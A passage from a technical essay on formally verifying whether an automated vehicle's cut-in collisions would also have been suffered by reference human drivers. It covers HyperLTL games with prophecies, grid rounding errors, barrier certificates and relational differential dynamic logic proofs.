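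The refuter sets the variable, and the modified formula requires the original condition only if the variable is always correct, so a refuter who sets it incorrectly loses. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that the original requirement holds exactly when the modified one does, so adding prophecies can't make a false requirement look true. The prophecies only help pick out one of the runs that the driver model already allows. This makes the reference driver appear to see the future, but the proof does not assume that a human could have known which car would move.

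Finding the right prophecies is the difficult part. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) proved in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* that for every finite system and every true forall-exists requirement, some finite set of prophecies lets the verifier win. For the simpler class of requirements whose violations can always be detected from a finite piece of the traces, they construct one prophecy for each combination of a system state and a state of the formula's automaton. Each prophecy indicates whether the verifier can still meet the condition after moving to that system state. The lenient reading belongs to this class if the model marks the end of each scenario, because one can compare the two outcomes at that point.

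Each prophecy doubles the number of states. One prophecy is manageable, but a separate one for each of the driver model's 3,220 states would multiply the state count by the same 970-digit number as before. The HyPro tool generates prophecies automatically but works only on small systems. In practice, an engineer would look for the few facts about the future that matter, such as which car will move.

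### Hiding information instead

Another way to make the game complete is to negate the requirement. The lenient reading fails exactly when some vehicle run collides although every reference run in the same scenario avoids a collision. This is an exists-forall statement, and one could play a game in which the first player tries to prove it by building the vehicle's run.

If that player can watch the reference driver, the result may be wrong. In the motorway example, the player would wait until the driver brakes or swerves and then move whichever car leaves the driver unharmed. The player would win, and we would wrongly conclude that the lenient reading fails. Beutner and Finkbeiner solve this in their 2025 work on games under partial information by letting each player see only their own trace and those earlier in the formula. The player who builds the vehicle's run must now choose a car without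 knowing what the driver has done. Whichever car it is, one of the driver's two options leads to a collision, so the player cannot win and we correctly conclude that the lenient reading holds.

They prove that this game always gives the right answer for exists-forall statements, so any forall-exists requirement can be settled by checking its negation, without prophecies. Solving the game by computer brings back the computational burden of the inclusion test, because the usual methods also track sets of states, in this case all the positions the hidden player might be in.

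The method also extends to formulas with more quantifier alternations, where the earlier game was unsound. It is incomplete for these formulas, but prophecies can help here too.

### Runs that are out of step

HyperLTL's tick-by-tick comparison causes no problem for the collisions themselves, because the formulas apply "eventually" to each trace separately, so the collisions need not occur on the same tick. From a gap of 110 cells, for example, the slowest reference driver crashes on tick 14 and the automated vehicle on tick 16.

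The difficulty is deciding whether the surroundings are the same. Suppose a car behind brakes as soon as the brake lights ahead come on. It brakes around tick 10 when following the automated vehicle, but anywhere between ticks 5 and 15 when following the reference driver. Requiring equal recordings is again too strict, because the same events happen in the same order on both traces.

Asynchronous HyperLTL removes this restriction by letting one trace stay at a state for several steps while the other moves on. A version of a trace with such repeated states is called a stuttering, and a formula can require that suitable stutterings exist. If the run with the earlier brake lights were held until the other caught up, the two sequences of events would line up.

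Model checking for this logic is undecidable in general, even for finite systems. Beutner and Finkbeiner therefore use another game, which is sound but can't always produce a proof. They prove that it always gives the right answer for some classes of formula. The game keeps a short window of recent states for each trace, with a pointer to the state currently being compared. The refuter extends the vehicle's trace, while the verifier extends the driver's trace and decides when each pointer moves forward. Earlier methods were limited to narrow classes of formula or to systems that end after a fixed number of steps, such as the cut-in.

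Unlimited stuttering would be too permissive for driving, however, because a car that brakes half a second after cutting in would count as behaving like one that brakes five seconds later, though the second leaves far more time to react. The formula would need to limit how far apart in time the two runs may drift, much like the time tolerance in the diesel tests.

### From the grid to the road

A model checker's verdict is a mathematical fact about the grid. In the example, it agrees with the exact calculation for delays of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, because the grid adds the same 0.3 metres to the distance each car needs. Other verdicts can be wrong, either passing a requirement that fails or rejecting one that holds.

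A vehicle with a delay of 1.54 seconds, which rounds to 15 ticks, is identical on the grid to the slowest reference driver and meets the lenient reading. In reality it needs 11.64 metres and the slowest driver needs 11.4, so at 11.5 metres the vehicle hits the car and no reference driver does. The grid also produces false alarms. From 115 cells, or about 8.6 metres, it shows the vehicle with the 1.0-second delay crashing while quicker drivers escape, but the actual vehicle would avoid the collision by about 20 centimetres. It is therefore worth recalculating any counterexample exactly before attributing the failure to the vehicle.

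To be safe, rounding must go against the vehicle and in the reference driver's favour. For instance, 1.54 seconds can be treated as 16 ticks for the vehicle and 15 for the driver. Assuming the worst for the driver too, as engineers often do to guard against rounding errors, would make the lenient reading easier to meet, just as a wider range of delays does.

The verdict also depends on the limits of the grid. The vehicle with a delay of 16 ticks fails the lenient reading only at gaps of 156 cells or more. At every smaller gap, both it and the slowest driver crash, so the vehicle would have passed if the model had stopped at 11 metres. The verdict also does not apply to closing speeds above 6 m/s or to a sensor that occasionally detects the other car late, unless the model includes them.

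A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes the model larger. Halving the tick to 0.05 seconds cuts the extra distance from 30 to 15 centimetres but increases the driver model from 3,220 states to about 25,000. A real gap can still fall between two cells, however small they are.

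## Barrier certificates for a vehicle with continuous motion

The cut-in grid has only a few thousand states, so a computer can check every one. A real gap can take infinitely many values even between 7.0 and 7.1 metres, so a search that visits states one by one never finishes. A proof about continuous motion has to cover whole regions of states at once.

### What algorithms can decide

Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied a very simple kind of continuous motion in *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*. They divide space into finitely many regions with flat sides. A point moves at a constant velocity within each region and changes direction only at the boundaries. For motion in a plane, they found an algorithm that always determines whether a point starting in one given area ever reaches another, but no such algorithm exists in three or more dimensions.

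These systems can imitate any computer, as *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) explains. Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a similar method for a related class of systems. They store a counter holding the whole number c as 1/2ᶜ, so adding one to the counter means halving the stored value. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. An algorithm that predicted whether the system reaches its target could therefore predict whether any program halts, which is impossible.

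This means that no single algorithm works for all such systems, but a particular system may still be easy. In the cut-in example, the gap needed for any delay d is 6d + 2.4.

Researchers have also found restricted classes in which reachability is decidable.

| Class | Motion allowed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-constant systems in a plane | straight lines | two dimensions |
| Timed automata | clocks that all run at the same rate | a clock can only be reset to zero |
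| Initialized rectangular automata | each variable changes at any rate within an interval | a variable gets a new value whenever its interval changes |
| O-minimal hybrid systems | complicated curves that do not oscillate for ever | every discrete step gives all variables new values, whatever the old ones were |
| STORMED hybrid systems | the same curves, and variables can keep their values | motion always makes progress in one overall direction, with a limited number of discrete steps |

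Timed automata are decidable because many clock readings are interchangeable. Two clocks at 1.3 and 2.7 seconds behave like two clocks at 1.1 and 2.2 seconds, since their whole parts agree and the same clock will reach a whole number first. Grouping such readings leaves finitely many cases. Krishna and Trivedi quote a bound that gives at most about 5.1 million cases for an automaton with ten modes, three clocks and time limits of up to 10.

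A braking car does not fit the rectangular class, because when the driver starts to brake, the gap begins to shrink at a different rate without jumping to a new value. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable. A gap that shrinks, stays constant and shrinks again is much like a stopwatch.

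*O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) introduced o-minimal systems, which have the same difficulty with values that carry over. *STORMED hybrid systems* (Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues) defines a class without this difficulty. A single cut-in might qualify for that class if the gap only shrinks and each driver brakes once, but an hour of driving with any number of decisions would not.

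### Why a finite model can mislead

Another option is to replace the continuous system with a finite model and run a model checker on it. In the lenient reading, the vehicle's traces are quantified by "for all", so by the theorem of Chalupa and colleagues the vehicle's model may add behaviours but not omit any. The driver's traces are quantified by "there is", so the driver's model may omit behaviours but not add any.

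Suppose the cells are 0.5 metres long, a tick lasts 0.1 seconds, and the closing speed is 6 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 0.6 metres per tick. From a gap between 11.5 and 12.0 metres, the next gap is between 10.9 and 11.4 metres, which overlaps two cells. A model with too many behaviours allows both. If the model always moves to the cell with the smaller gap, the gap shrinks by a metre per tick, and the slowest modelled driver hits the car after 1.2 seconds, before braking. No real reference driver collides from that starting gap, since even the slowest needs only 11.4 metres to avoid a collision. But this impossible crash would excuse a vehicle with a delay of 1.6 seconds, which does hit the car from a starting gap of 11.7 metres.

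A model with too few behaviours keeps a step from one cell to another only if every gap in the first cell can make it. Here some gaps lead to one cell and some to the other, so the model keeps no steps. The modelled driver then has no runs, and no collision can be excused. Cells of 0.6 metres would solve the problem at full speed, but not once the driver brakes and the distance per tick changes.

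Engineers often justify a finite model with a simulation relation, which matches every step of the real system with a step of the model. The model then has all the real traces but may also have extra ones. Anand and colleagues warn that such relations may not preserve hyperproperties, and the impossible crash shows one way this can happen.

A bisimulation matches steps in both directions, so the two systems have the same set of traces and satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas, whose truth depends only on that set. Several of the decidable classes are decidable because a finite bisimulation exists. However, the traces that Krishna and Trivedi define list events in order without the times between them, so comparing two traces cannot establish whether the other car braked at the same moment in both. Once times are included, no algorithm can always decide whether one timed automaton can match every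 trace of another. The problem becomes decidable if all runs have a limited duration, as they do in a cut-in.

A program's variables can also take infinitely many values, so software verification faces the same difficulty. As with test drives, a sample of a program's traces cannot refute a forall-exists requirement, according to *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025). In *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) use predicate abstraction, which replaces the variables' values with a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the driver's gap is no larger than the vehicle's". Within that abstraction, they look for a strategy that constructs the "there is" trace. Their method is for programs, but certificates for continuous motion also depend on such a strategy.

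### A certificate for one vehicle

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. It proves that a system starting in a set A never reaches a set of bad states if it meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 everywhere in A.
- B is above 0 at every bad state.
- B never increases from one step to the next, whatever the input.

The barrier function then stays at or below 0 along any run that starts in A. Since it is above 0 at every bad state, the run never reaches one. The input is anything that affects the next state but isn't part of the current state, such as a choice of acceleration.

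The cut-in has a simple certificate. Let g be the gap, v the closing speed and r the remaining delay, and take

B = vr + v²/15 − g,

the distance the car still needs minus the distance it has. During the delay, a tick of τ seconds takes vτ metres off both vr and g. During braking at 7.5 m/s², it takes vτ − 3.75τ² metres off both v²/15 and g. B therefore stays constant. After a collision g is negative, which makes B positive. The automated vehicle with the 1.0-second delay starts with B = 8.4 − g, so it never collides from a gap of 8.4 metres or more. The proof covers every such gap, with no rounding and no upper limit.

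### A certificate for two runs

Anand and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of runs. Their augmented barrier certificate B is a function of both states in a product system. It must be at most 0 at every pair in A and above 0 at every bad pair. The third condition depends on the quantifiers. For a forall-exists requirement, it is that for every state x₁, input w₁ and state x₂, there is an input w₂ such that B does not increase when both systems take one step.

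Each input thus takes the quantifier of its trace, but "for every" applies to both states, even though the second belongs to the "there is" trace. If the condition required a suitable input in only some state of the reference driver, a proof could rely on the driver being 9 metres behind the other car at one step and 5 metres behind it at the next, without showing that the driver can get from one position to the other. The driver may have no suitable input in the state that the previous step actually led to.

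The choice of w₂ can depend on both current states and on w₁, but not on what the vehicle does later. This method can therefore fail to prove requirements that are true, for the same reason as AutoHyper's game method.

One certificate is enough for requirements of the form "from A, never reach a bad pair". For other HyperLTL formulas, Anand and colleagues build a Büchi automaton for the negation of the condition. Any violation must follow a lasso, which is a path to an accepting state followed by a loop. A certificate can rule out a lasso by showing that one of its transitions never follows another. If certificates rule out every lasso, the requirement holds.

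In general, a single certificate must make all the cuts, because two certificates could require conflicting inputs. Forall-exists requirements often allow separate certificates, because whoever chooses the "there is" trace knows both states and the other trace's input. Even so, the number of possible combinations of cuts can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton.

### Searching for a certificate

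Anand and colleagues use a computer to find the function B, which they write as a polynomial of a chosen degree, such as 2, with unknown coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial never to be negative. This is hard to check directly, so they require the polynomial to be a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, 2x² − 4x + 3 equals 2(x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. Semidefinite programming, a well-developed kind of numerical optimisation, can search for coefficients that make all these polynomials sums of squares. They use the same search to look for a polynomial rule that gives the "there is" input.

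The method requires the system's next state to be a polynomial function of its current state and input. The gap formula is polynomial in each phase of the cut-in, but three different formulas apply as the driver waits, brakes and then holds a steady speed. Anand and colleagues suggest other solvers or neural networks for systems that are not polynomial.

Time is also discrete, so the proof covers only the sampled moments. At a junction, a crossing car might enter and leave the vehicle's path between two samples.

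Raising the polynomial's degree also increases the number of coefficients the search must find. With four variables, a polynomial of degree 2 has 15 coefficients and one of degree 4 has 70. With the positions and speeds of three cars in each of two runs, there are 12 variables, and degree 4 requires 1,820 coefficients. If the search fails, the result is "inconclusive", because the requirement may be false, or a certificate may exist that has a higher degree or is not a polynomial. The search can also miss a certificate of the right degree, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

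### The vehicle example

Anand and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle in a single lane, with a requirement about secrecy rather than collisions. In their example, the vehicle carries cash from a bank, and an intruder who can observe its speed must not learn where it started. This requirement, called approximate initial-state opacity, is forall-exists. For every run that starts in the secret area, there must be a run that starts outside it and always has nearly the same speed.

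The vehicle has position s, speed v and acceleration w, and each time step lasts one unit:

s becomes s + v + w/2

v becomes v + w

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Position | 0 to 8 |
| Speed | 0 to 0.6 |
| Acceleration | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Secret starting positions | 0 to 1 |
| Tolerance for the speed difference | 0.15 |

The search found a certificate of degree 2 in about 35 seconds on an ordinary computer. Its largest terms add up to roughly 58.8(v₁ − v₂)² − 1.4, which changes sign when the speeds differ by about 0.156. The function is therefore close to a direct measure of whether the speeds are within the tolerance. For the second run, the search found the input rule

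w₂ = 0.983v₁² − v₂² + w₁.

To leave room for numerical error, the researchers counted a pair as bad only if the squared speed difference was at least 0.15² + 0.01. The certificate therefore proves only that the difference stays below about 0.18.

The input rule can also give accelerations outside the permitted range. If v₁ is 0.6 and v₂ is 0.45, the rule gives w₂ = 0.15 + w₁, which is above the limit of 0.04 for every permitted w₁. The published search conditions do not ensure that the rule stays within the range, so this needs a separate check. A simpler rule, w₂ = w₁, works here because the speed difference never changes if the second vehicle copies the first one's acceleration.

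Finally, the theory assumes that the vehicle never leaves its permitted range of positions, but at top speed it crosses the whole 8-unit range in 14 steps. If we ignore the limits on position, we can prove opacity without a certificate, because a second vehicle that starts outside the secret area at the same speed and copies every acceleration will always match the first vehicle's speed. The example shows how the method works on a forall-exists requirement, but it is too easy to show how well the method would work on a difficult one.

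### Applying the method to the reference driver

The following proof for the lenient reading is illustrative and does not come from Anand and colleagues. It uses the same idea of copying an input.

Let g₁ and v₁ be the automated vehicle's gap and closing speed, and g₂ and v₂ the reference driver's. They brake at b₁ and b₂, and the car that cuts in brakes at c in both runs. In a tick of τ seconds, each run changes as follows:

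v becomes v + (c − b)τ

g becomes g − vτ + (b − c)τ²/2

The aim is to keep the driver's gap no larger than the vehicle's (g₂ ≤ g₁) and the driver's closing speed no lower (v₂ ≥ v₁). Both inequalities hold at the start because the two runs begin in the same situation. Suppose they hold before some tick, and the driver brakes no harder than the vehicle during it (b₂ ≤ b₁). The driver starts the tick with at least the vehicle's closing speed and loses no more of it, so v₂ ≥ v₁ still holds. The driver also starts with a gap no larger than the vehicle's and closes at least as much of it, so g₂ ≤ g₁ still holds. By the time the vehicle's gap reaches zero, the driver's has too, so the driver has also collided and the vehicle is excused.

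This becomes an augmented certificate if B is 0 where both inequalities hold and 1 everywhere else. The region where B is 0 also needs a condition on the remaining delays, so that the driver can always wait as long as the vehicle does. If the other car keeps its speed, the driver can go on braking after the vehicle has matched that speed, because the driver's gap to that car is still shrinking.

The other car's braking c cancels out, so the proof holds however that car brakes or accelerates, as long as it does the same in both runs. But if the other driver reacts to the vehicle behind, c may differ between the runs, and then the proof fails.

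The driver in this proof copies a vehicle that the driver would never see in reality. This is harmless for the same reason that foresight in prophecy variables is harmless. In discussing controller design, Anand and colleagues similarly point out that an input rule that depends on another run is fine for verification but cannot be built into a real controller.

A sum-of-squares search might not find this proof, because the region where both inequalities hold has a corner, and no polynomial is at most 0 on that region and above 0 everywhere else. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) describes how to verify systems with simpler functions than a single certificate would need. This might help with such corners, but the paper deals with requirements on single traces.

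The search also needs some distance between the states that a run can reach and the bad ones. If the driver copies the vehicle exactly, both gaps reach zero together, and this state is arbitrarily close to a bad one in which the driver stops just short. Counting an outcome as bad only if the driver has at least 10 centimetres to spare could create the needed distance, but it would slightly weaken the requirement.

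### When the comparison breaks down

The proof works if the driver model has a run that brakes no earlier and no harder than the vehicle. This condition is not necessary, as the third case below shows. In all three cases the other car keeps its speed, and the vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s².

| Vehicle | Reference driver | Gap and speed comparison | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits 1.0 s | waits 0.5 to 1.5 s, brakes at 7.5 m/s² | can be kept up | holds |
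| waits 1.6 s | waits 0.5 to 1.5 s, brakes at 7.5 m/s² | breaks after 1.5 s | fails |
| waits 1.0 s | always waits 0.9 s, brakes at 5 m/s² | breaks after 0.9 s | holds |

In the third case, the driver brakes first and briefly has the lower closing speed. But the driver needs 9.0 metres to avoid a collision and the vehicle needs only 8.4, so whenever the vehicle collides, the driver does too.

A different certificate proves this. For each run, it calculates the distance still needed minus the distance available, as in the certificate for one vehicle, and then subtracts the driver's figure from the vehicle's. The result starts at 8.4 − 9.0 = −0.6 and never changes. So once both have matched the other car's speed, the driver's gap is 0.6 metres smaller than the vehicle's, if we let gaps become negative after a collision. Both certificates compare the cars at equal times, but comparing them at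 equal positions is also possible.

Steering makes the proof harder. If the vehicle swerves and hits a car in the next lane, the gap ahead is irrelevant to whether a driver who stayed in the lane would have crashed. A driver who steers may also miss the car ahead despite being closer to it and faster than the vehicle. For the lenient reading, this second problem disappears if the model also allows the driver to stay in the lane and brake, because one colliding run is enough. Otherwise the proof also needs the sideways positions, and perhaps a different relation for each manoeuvre.

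The vehicle and the driver may also notice the other car at different times. If the vehicle's sensors miss it for 0.8 seconds and the system then takes its usual 1.0 second, the total delay of 1.8 seconds is longer than any reference driver's. If the sensors detect the car earlier than a human would, the proof still works because the driver can brake later. It is harder to assess a vehicle that brakes, briefly loses track of the car and releases the brakes after 1.7 seconds, then brakes again. Every reference driver is braking by the time it releases, so none of them can match the release. The lenient reading could still hold, but it would need a different proof.

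The strict reading requires the opposite relation, in which the vehicle always keeps a gap no smaller than any reference driver's and a closing speed no larger. The proof must hold for all inputs to both runs, so the vehicle's control rule must guarantee that it brakes at least as early and as hard as the quickest driver.

A more recent method may be useful when drivers' reaction times are modelled as probabilities. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops certificates for probabilistic hyperproperties of systems that evolve partly at random. The method combines the system with an automaton for the requirement and bounds the probability of reaching certain states, without dividing the state space into cells. The properties concern what an outside observer can infer from a system's outputs, as in the cash-transport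 example, and are defined over finite traces.

A similar approach might bound C(x), the probability that de Gelder and Op den Camp's driver fails to prevent a collision, over a region of scenarios instead of one scenario at a time. An upper bound of 0.4 would establish that every collision in the region was reasonably preventable, but a bound of 0.6 would be inconclusive because the true probability could be above or below 0.5.

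## Proofs about two cars in differential dynamic logic

Anand and colleagues' certificates cover only sampled moments, and their search works best when a single polynomial formula describes all the motion. Differential dynamic logic (dL), developed by the computer scientist André Platzer, treats time as continuous and can handle a car that switches freely between waiting and braking. But people have to find much of the proof themselves. They model the car as a program containing differential equations and use the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that it meets the requirement.

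### One braking car

Programs in dL consist of a few simple parts.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := * | gives x any value at all |
| ?P | continues if P is true and otherwise discards the run |
| { x′ = e & Q } | changes x at the rate e for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, or not at all |

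Suppose a car has s metres left before a point where it must have stopped, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. With v for the speed and a for the acceleration, the program is

( control; t := 0; { s′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*

The control part sets a. The differential equation then moves the car for up to T seconds without letting it reverse.

The formula [α] P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ P means that P is true after some run. Safety must hold for every run, so it is written here as [car] s ≥ 0. This formula is only about the end of each run, but it covers the whole journey because a run may end at any moment.

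Suppose the car brakes at b. As in the barrier certificate for one vehicle, its stopping distance, v²/(2b), shrinks as fast as the remaining distance, s, so s − v²/(2b) stays constant, which is a differential invariant. Its proof uses only rates of change, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes such proofs as much easier than those that use the differential equation's solution. The loop invariant is s ≥ v²/(2b).

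Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved five versions of such a controller safe. Each version forwards the acceleration that another controller requests unless this would be dangerous, in which case it brakes fully. The request can be any value within fixed limits, so the proofs hold even if it comes from a machine-learning system. Selvaraj et al. found all the loop invariants by hand.

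One version also shows why continuous time matters. The controller calculates where the requested acceleration will take the car in T seconds and whether it could still stop from there. Suppose T is 1 second, the speed is 1 m/s, the request is to brake at 2 m/s², and full braking is 5 m/s². The car stops after half a second and needs 0.25 metres, but the obvious formula treats it as then driving backwards and gives a safe distance of only 0.1 metres. Selvaraj and colleagues treat this case separately. They point out that the faulty formula would have been provable if their model had checked safety only at the end of each full interval.

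In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove that the safe distances in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) surveys an extension of differential dynamic logic designed for systems with any number of cars. In all these proofs the cars share a single run, so "no collision" is still a trace property. The comparative requirement is harder because the vehicle and the reference driver are in different runs.

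### Two cars and a wall

In *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019) extended dL to compare two runs, because they wanted to prove statements such as "braking earlier means hitting the obstacle more slowly". Their examples came from work with an industrial partner, and they thank three Mazda engineers for discussions.

In the main example, two cars start from rest 1 metre from a wall and accelerate towards it at 1 and 2 m/s². With constant acceleration a, a car starting from rest reaches a speed of √(2ad) after a distance d, so the two cars hit the wall at √2 (about 1.4) and 2 m/s.

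The second car is faster at the wall, but this does not follow just from its accelerating harder at every moment. It arrives after 1 second and the first car after 1.4 seconds, so the first has longer to gain speed. Suppose the first car switches to 10 m/s² after 1 second, just as the second reaches the wall. The first car still has half a metre to go and hits the wall at 3.3 m/s, faster than the second car did, although it accelerated less while both were moving.

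Kolčák and colleagues therefore compare the cars at equal positions, which they call time stretching. It is like speeding up a film of the slower car so that it always stays level with the faster one. If v is the slower car's speed and V the faster car's, the film must run at V/v times normal speed, about 1.41 in the example. The slower car's position then changes at v × V/v = V, the same rate as the faster car's. If its acceleration is a, its speed v rises at a × V/v.

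Ordinary dL can express the comparison by running the two cars' programs one after the other, with separate variables. This is equivalent to a product system. But the rule for differential invariants applies to one set of differential equations at a time, so it can't relate two cars whose motions are run in sequence. Stretching puts both cars into a single set of equations.

The synchronization rule turns this idea into a proof step. For each car, the person writing the proof picks a quantity to line the runs up by, usually the position, and then has to prove five things:

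1. The two quantities are equal at the start.
2. They are equal whenever the comparison applies, in this case when both cars are at the wall.
3. The first car's quantity strictly increases throughout its run.
4. The second car's quantity strictly increases throughout its run.
5. The comparison holds for the combined equations.

The first four are usually easy. Kolčák and colleagues added the rule to KeYmaera X and used it in three case studies.

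#### Constant acceleration

The first is a general version of the wall example. The faster car has acceleration A, starting speed U and current speed V, and the slower car has a, u and v, with a ≤ A and u ≤ U. Both start with a positive speed, since a car at rest would violate the third or fourth condition. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the original example, in which both cars start from rest.

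A computer search found the invariant

A(v² − u²) = a(V² − U²).

Kolčák and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for the equation A(v² − u²) = a(V² − U²), but there is a simple one. If a car starts at speed u and has constant acceleration a, its speed v after a distance d satisfies v² − u² = 2ad. For the other car, V² − U² = 2Ad. The cars have covered the same distance, so both sides of the equation equal 2aAd. Since a ≤ A, v² has grown by no more than V², and since u ≤ U, it follows that v ≤ V.

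#### Two kinds of drag

In the second case study, two objects with speeds V and v slow down in different fluids, the first at the rate V² and the second at the rate v. The claim is that if the first starts at least as fast as the second, and no faster than 1, it is at least as fast at any given position. Solving the equations requires logarithms and exponentials, which KeYmaera X could not express. Kolčák and colleagues did not want to add them because that would make the arithmetic behind dL undecidable.

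Stretching makes the proof short. The second object now loses speed at the rate v × V/v = V, and the first at the rate V². Since V never exceeds 1, V² is at most V, so the first object stays at least as fast as the second.

#### A simplified model

The third case study compares a car with a simplified model of itself. The real car accelerates at rate *a* up to a certain speed and at a lower rate after that, while the simplified car always accelerates at rate *a*. The aim is to use the simplified car as a safe bound on the real one.

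According to the paper's text, the simplified car is at least as fast as the real one at every position, but the inequality in the formula is reversed. The text is right. For example, if both cars start at 1 m/s and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the real car's acceleration drops to 1 m/s² once it reaches 2 m/s, then after 2.75 metres the real car is travelling at 2.8 m/s and the simplified one at 3.5 m/s. The error does not affect the method, which synchronises the two cars before the switch and then after it.

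### What the synchronization rule cannot prove

None of the three case studies includes a car that brakes to a standstill. The rule cannot cover such a car's motion all the way to the stop, because the car's position stops increasing there. In the cut-in, a driver avoids the collision by reducing the closing speed to zero, so that the gap stops shrinking.

One can limit the comparison to the time before that. The rule then proves statements of the form "if the vehicle and the driver both hit the car ahead, the driver hits it at least as fast". But if the driver stops before hitting the car ahead, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true whatever the vehicle does. The lenient reading requires a proof that the driver hits the car.

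The rule also compares dynamics that have only one run from each starting state. The KeYmaera X version allows some choices within the programs, but the result is then a forall-forall statement about every pair of runs, which suits the strict reading but not the lenient one.

Another extension, differential refinement logic, does contain a forall-exists comparison. Program α refines program β if, for every state that α can reach, some run of β reaches the same state (Prebet and Platzer 2026, *Refactoring-as-Propositions*). KeYmaera X now supports this logic. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer 2024) shows that an algorithm can decide refinement for a limited class of programs.

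In the example cut-in, the automated vehicle waits 1.0 second, the reference driver waits between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and they otherwise behave alike. The vehicle's program therefore refines the driver's. The driver could have had any crash that the vehicle has, so the lenient reading holds. A vehicle that waits only 0.3 seconds reaches states that no reference driver reaches, so it would fail a refinement check even though it is safer than every reference driver.

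### The lenient reading as a formula

Both kinds of run can appear in one dL formula. The lenient reading becomes

start → [vehicle] ⟨driver⟩ ( c₁ = 1 → c₂ = 1 )

In words, after every run of the vehicle, some run of the reference driver includes a collision if the vehicle had one. The variables c₁ and c₂ start at 0 and change to 1 when a collision occurs. The formula refers only to the state at the end of each run, so these variables are needed to record any earlier collision.

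Adding such a variable is safe as long as the program only assigns values to it. Prebet and Platzer show what can go wrong otherwise with an example that adds a new variable x and the steps "check that x is 0, then set x to 1" to a program. This is harmless if the steps run once. In a loop, however, the check fails in the second round and discards the run, although nothing else in the program uses x.

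The strict reading requires more than replacing ⟨driver⟩ with [driver]. A driver's run may end at any moment, even before the driver has had time to crash, and every such run would count as an escape. The formula must therefore discard the runs that end too early:

start → [vehicle] [driver; ?t ≥ 2.3] ( c₁ = 1 → c₂ = 1 )

Here t is the time since the driver's run began, and 2.3 seconds is the end already set for the cut-in.

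In the lenient formula, the driver's program starts when the vehicle's run is over, so the driver's choices can depend on everything that happened in that run. Whoever writes the proof can therefore handle the motorway case where AutoHyper's game method failed, with one car waiting on each side, by making the driver brake or swerve depending on which car moved.

This works only if some variable still records which car moved. A program has a fixed number of variables, so it is hard to store the movements of a car that can make a new decision every tenth of a second for an unlimited time. Storing them is much easier if a few numbers, such as a constant braking rate, describe them.

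### Supplying a witness

Proving an "every run" statement requires an invariant, while proving a "some run" statement requires a witness. The witness specifies the run by giving the value chosen at each free choice, the branch taken, the number of times each loop repeats and how long each motion lasts.

The lenient reading of the cut-in illustrates both parts. The certificate for one vehicle already proves that the automated vehicle can collide only if the starting gap g is below 8.4 metres. For the driver, we choose a delay of 1.5 seconds and let the car coast at its closing speed of 6 m/s until the gap closes, which takes g/6 seconds. That is less than 1.4 seconds, so the driver collides before starting to brake, which completes the proof.

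To prove that the safe distances cannot be any shorter, Strauss and Mitsch started the cars slightly closer together and proved that some run ends in a collision. As a witness, they gave a run that uses the worst permitted accelerations and goes through the control loop twice. Two rounds are necessary because one car may stop before the other. In the second round, the stopped car's acceleration becomes zero, which allows time to continue until the other car has stopped too.

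If nobody knows in advance how many rounds a loop needs, the proof requires a progress argument. A typical argument is that each round shortens the gap by at least 10 centimetres, so 84 rounds are enough to shorten it by 8.4 metres.

To prove that a continuously moving object reaches its target, one must show more than that the gap keeps shrinking. The object from the second case study loses speed at the rate v. If it starts at 1 m/s, it travels 0.63 metres in 1 second, 0.86 in 2 seconds and 0.95 in 3 seconds. It never stops, but it never reaches 1 metre. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) derives dL proof rules for showing that a system reaches its target. Such arguments are evidently difficult even for experts, since the paper also corrects several errors in published ones.

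The rules of dL eliminate the programs and leave formulas about real numbers. An algorithm can decide any such formula made of polynomials, but in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially. Comparing two runs roughly doubles the number of variables. Even for single runs, Strauss and Mitsch made their proofs manageable by first proving intermediate facts that matched parts of the safe-distance formula with parts of the equations of motion.

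### Filtering out the other drivers

Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall*, developed a method that separates the choice of a witness from the rest of the proof. Suppose one program picks any whole number x and another picks any whole number y. The claim is that for every x there can be a y equal to it. The method has three steps:

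1. Filter the second program's runs by keeping only those in which y = x.
2. Before the filter, check that at least one such y exists.
3. Prove that x and y are equal in all the remaining pairs of runs.

The second step rules out trivial proofs, because a filter that removed every run would make any claim true. The third step is an ordinary forall-forall proof, for which tools already exist.

Now suppose the second program doubles y after picking it. The filter y = x passes the check, but the final numbers differ, so the third step fails. The filter 2y = x would make them equal, but it fails the check when x is odd. The proof should fail, because the claim is false for odd numbers.

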